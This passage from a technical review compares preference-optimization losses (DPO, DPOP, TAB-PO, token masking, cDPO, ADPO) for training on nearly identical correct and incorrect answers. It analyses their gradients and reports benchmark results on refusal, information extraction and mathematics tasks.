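Razin and colleagues trained models to refuse unsafe requests, and compared adding a supervised term on the chosen answers with removing the pairs that have a high CHES score. DPO alone had more than halved the refusal rate of Llama-3-8B-Instruct and lowered that of Gemma-2B-IT from 80.5% to 54.8%. The supervised term prevented this drop, but plain DPO on only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-normalised CHES scores raised refusals more. Keeping up to 15% of the pairs worked about as well, but the refusal rate fell again when more were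 kept.

In this task, some pairs contained no refusal, so the chosen answer complied with an unsafe request and the supervised term directly trained the model to do the same. Filtering tended to remove those pairs. In mathematics the chosen solution is normally correct, so the term doesn't have this problem.

Filtering would also do more harm in mathematics. A few percent of the pairs may be enough to teach a model to refuse, but a model learning arithmetic and algebra needs examples of many kinds of problem. In a dataset built by corrupting correct solutions, all the pairs are close, so the filter would have few clearly different ones to keep. It is an open question whether the CHES ranking would pick out the harmful pairs in such a dataset.

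### A separate switch for each token

Fodeh and colleagues replaced the whole-solution switch with one for each token. Their loss, Token-Adaptive Barrier Preference Optimization (TAB-PO), is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{TAB-PO}} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} + \lambda\,\frac{\sum_t s_t\,\big[-\log\pi_\theta(y_{w,t} \mid x, y_{w,<t})\big]}{\max\!\big(1, \sum_t s_t\big)}$$

where $s_t$ is 1 if the model currently gives the chosen token $y_{w,t}$ a probability below a threshold $\tau$, and 0 otherwise. The added term is an NLL term averaged over the tokens below the threshold. In the standard settings, $\tau = 0.87$, $\lambda = 0.5$ and $\beta = 0.5$.

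Higher probabilities on other tokens don't turn this term off. In the example where the probability of the second 12 fell from 0.9 to 0.18, the term would apply once that probability dropped below 0.87. The threshold is absolute, so the term also applies to tokens that were already unlikely under the reference model, including those in the shared prefix.

The strength of the added term depends on how many tokens are below the threshold. At the start of training, DPO gives each chosen token's gradient a weight of 0.25. If one token is below the threshold, the added term raises its weight to 0.75, but if ten are, it raises each one's weight to only 0.30.

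TAB-PO misses small drops in probability spread across many tokens. If all twelve tokens of the pens suffix fell from 0.999 to 0.88, none would be below the threshold, but their joint probability would drop from 0.99 to 0.22. DPOP would penalize this drop unless gains elsewhere in the solution offset it.

Fodeh and colleagues tested the loss on their structured records, an information extraction task. Many rejected records were copies of the correct one with a single label changed to another that the model often confused with it. The table shows how F1, which combines precision and recall, changed from the supervised baseline for the main labels in PV-Miner, a dataset of patient messages. Each figure is the mean of three runs.

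| Model | DPO | DPOP | TAB-PO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | +0.25 | +0.33 | +3.89 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | −0.32 | −0.23 | +5.37 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | −0.29 | −0.06 | +1.28 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | −5.10 | −3.62 | +5.36 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | −1.70 | −1.55 | +4.47 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | +3.37 | +3.42 | +6.57 |

DPOP beat DPO on every model, but by less than a quarter of a point on all except Qwen2.5-1.5B, which is disappointing for a loss designed for nearly identical answers. The penalty may have rarely been active, or falling log-probability may not have been the main problem. TAB-PO did much better than both. On SciERC, a dataset of scientific abstracts, it improved relation extraction by an average of 7.93 points over supervised training. Across both datasets, it beat the best competing loss in 39 of 42 comparisons, and the three exceptions were all scores for locating the right passage.

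The evidence that the token-level switch caused the improvement is weaker. TAB-PO adds more supervised training on correct records, and it was not compared with DPO plus an always-active NLL term. The threshold experiments, whose reference scores match those of Llama-3.2-3B, suggest that the extra training may matter more than selecting tokens.

| Threshold $\tau$ | PV-Miner main-label F1 |
|---|---|
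| 0.25 | 61.58 |
| 0.50 | 78.50 |
| 0.87 | 80.49 |
| 0.95 | 80.31 |

Raising the threshold to 0.95, which applies the term to more tokens, made almost no difference. Lowering it to 0.25 was much worse than using DPO alone, which scored 74.80. This may be because the term then puts its full weight on a few very unlikely tokens. Increasing $\lambda$ from 0.5 to 2 improved the score to 81.55, which also suggests that more supervised training was useful.

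TAB-PO could be less suited to worked solutions than to records. A record has one right label, so a low probability usually means the model is uncertain about the answer, whereas in a solution it often just means that there are several good ways to continue. TAB-PO would keep pushing the model towards the dataset's wording, which would dilute the training signal from the numbers.

### Weighting and masking tokens

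The other approach changes how much each token counts in the margin. Yuan and colleagues propose a mask that is learned during training, with a penalty on the number of tokens it keeps. The mask is meant to keep tokens like 12 and 14 and drop the identical text around them, but they give no results for it. It could also keep the wrong tokens. Text that becomes very unlikely after an error increases the margin, so keeping it may be worth the penalty even if the text is correct.

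When solutions are deliberately corrupted, the changed token is already known, so the mask doesn't have to be learned. Keeping only that token in copy A would stop the direct push on the suffix, but it would add nothing that raises the probability of the correct solution. The remaining token would have to supply the whole margin, and Razin and colleagues showed that the preferred token's probability can collapse even when that token is the whole answer.

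Yuan and colleagues also propose dividing each solution's gradient by its norm before subtracting. To first order, the update then can't lower the chosen solution's probability or raise the rejected one's. In the two-parameter example, the chosen log-probability would rise by about 0.10 times the step size, and the rejected one would fall by 0.16 times the step size. The drawback is that training has to compute the two gradients separately for every pair.

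cDPO, a weighting method from *Critical Tokens Matter* (2024), has been tested on mathematics. It tries to identify the tokens most responsible for the error in an incorrect solution by comparing their probabilities under models trained on correct solutions and models trained on incorrect ones. Each token $j$ of the rejected solution gets a score $s_j$, which is low for tokens that seem responsible, and its term in the margin is multiplied by $1 - s_j$. The chosen solution keeps its full weight.

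Under this scheme, the gradients on the shared prefix no longer cancel. A prefix token with a score of 0.9 counts fully in the chosen solution but only 0.1 in the rejected one, so 90% of the upward push from the chosen solution remains. Suffix tokens can also benefit. With the earlier probabilities of 0.9 and 0.6 and full carry-over, a suffix token of copy A changes by $C(0.015 - 0.06(1 - s_j))$, so it gains probability if its score is above 0.75. These gains depend on accurate scores, because a correct token with a low score is treated almost as it is in DPO.

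*Autoregressive Direct Preference Optimization* (Oi, Ukai and colleagues, 2026) compares cDPO with DPO after training on GSM8K. It also tests the loss it proposes, ADPO, which divides both solutions into 256 segments and applies a separate sigmoid to each pair of segments. The table gives accuracy in percent, with GSM8K first and MATH-500 second.

| Model | DPO | cDPO | ADPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 64.4 / 18.0 | 67.9 / 16.8 | 68.1 / 21.0 |
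| Gemma-3-12B | 77.0 / 39.8 | 77.2 / 38.6 | 78.3 / 41.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | 87.0 / 53.8 | 91.0 / 56.8 | 88.1 / 55.4 |
| DeepSeek-Math-7B | 67.8 / 32.0 | 72.9 / 33.4 | 70.0 / 33.4 |

On GSM8K, cDPO was better than DPO for all four models, by 3.5 to 5.1 points for three of them. On MATH-500, it was better for two models and worse for the other two, and most of those differences amount to six or seven problems. However, Oi and colleagues trained cDPO at twice DPO's learning rate, because they found that it needed a larger one. They did not report DPO at the higher rate, so some of the improvement could come from the learning rate.

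ADPO used the same learning rate as DPO and beat it in all eight comparisons. Oi and colleagues also found that ADPO raised the log-probabilities of the chosen solutions and lowered those of the rejected ones. They did not control how similar the two solutions were, and near-copies may be a harder case. Under DPO, a large margin at 12 and 14 reduces the update to all the other tokens in the pair. With a sigmoid for each segment, that margin doesn't reduce the update to other segments, so copy A's identical suffix would keep receiving the harmful update until each segment had built up its own margin.
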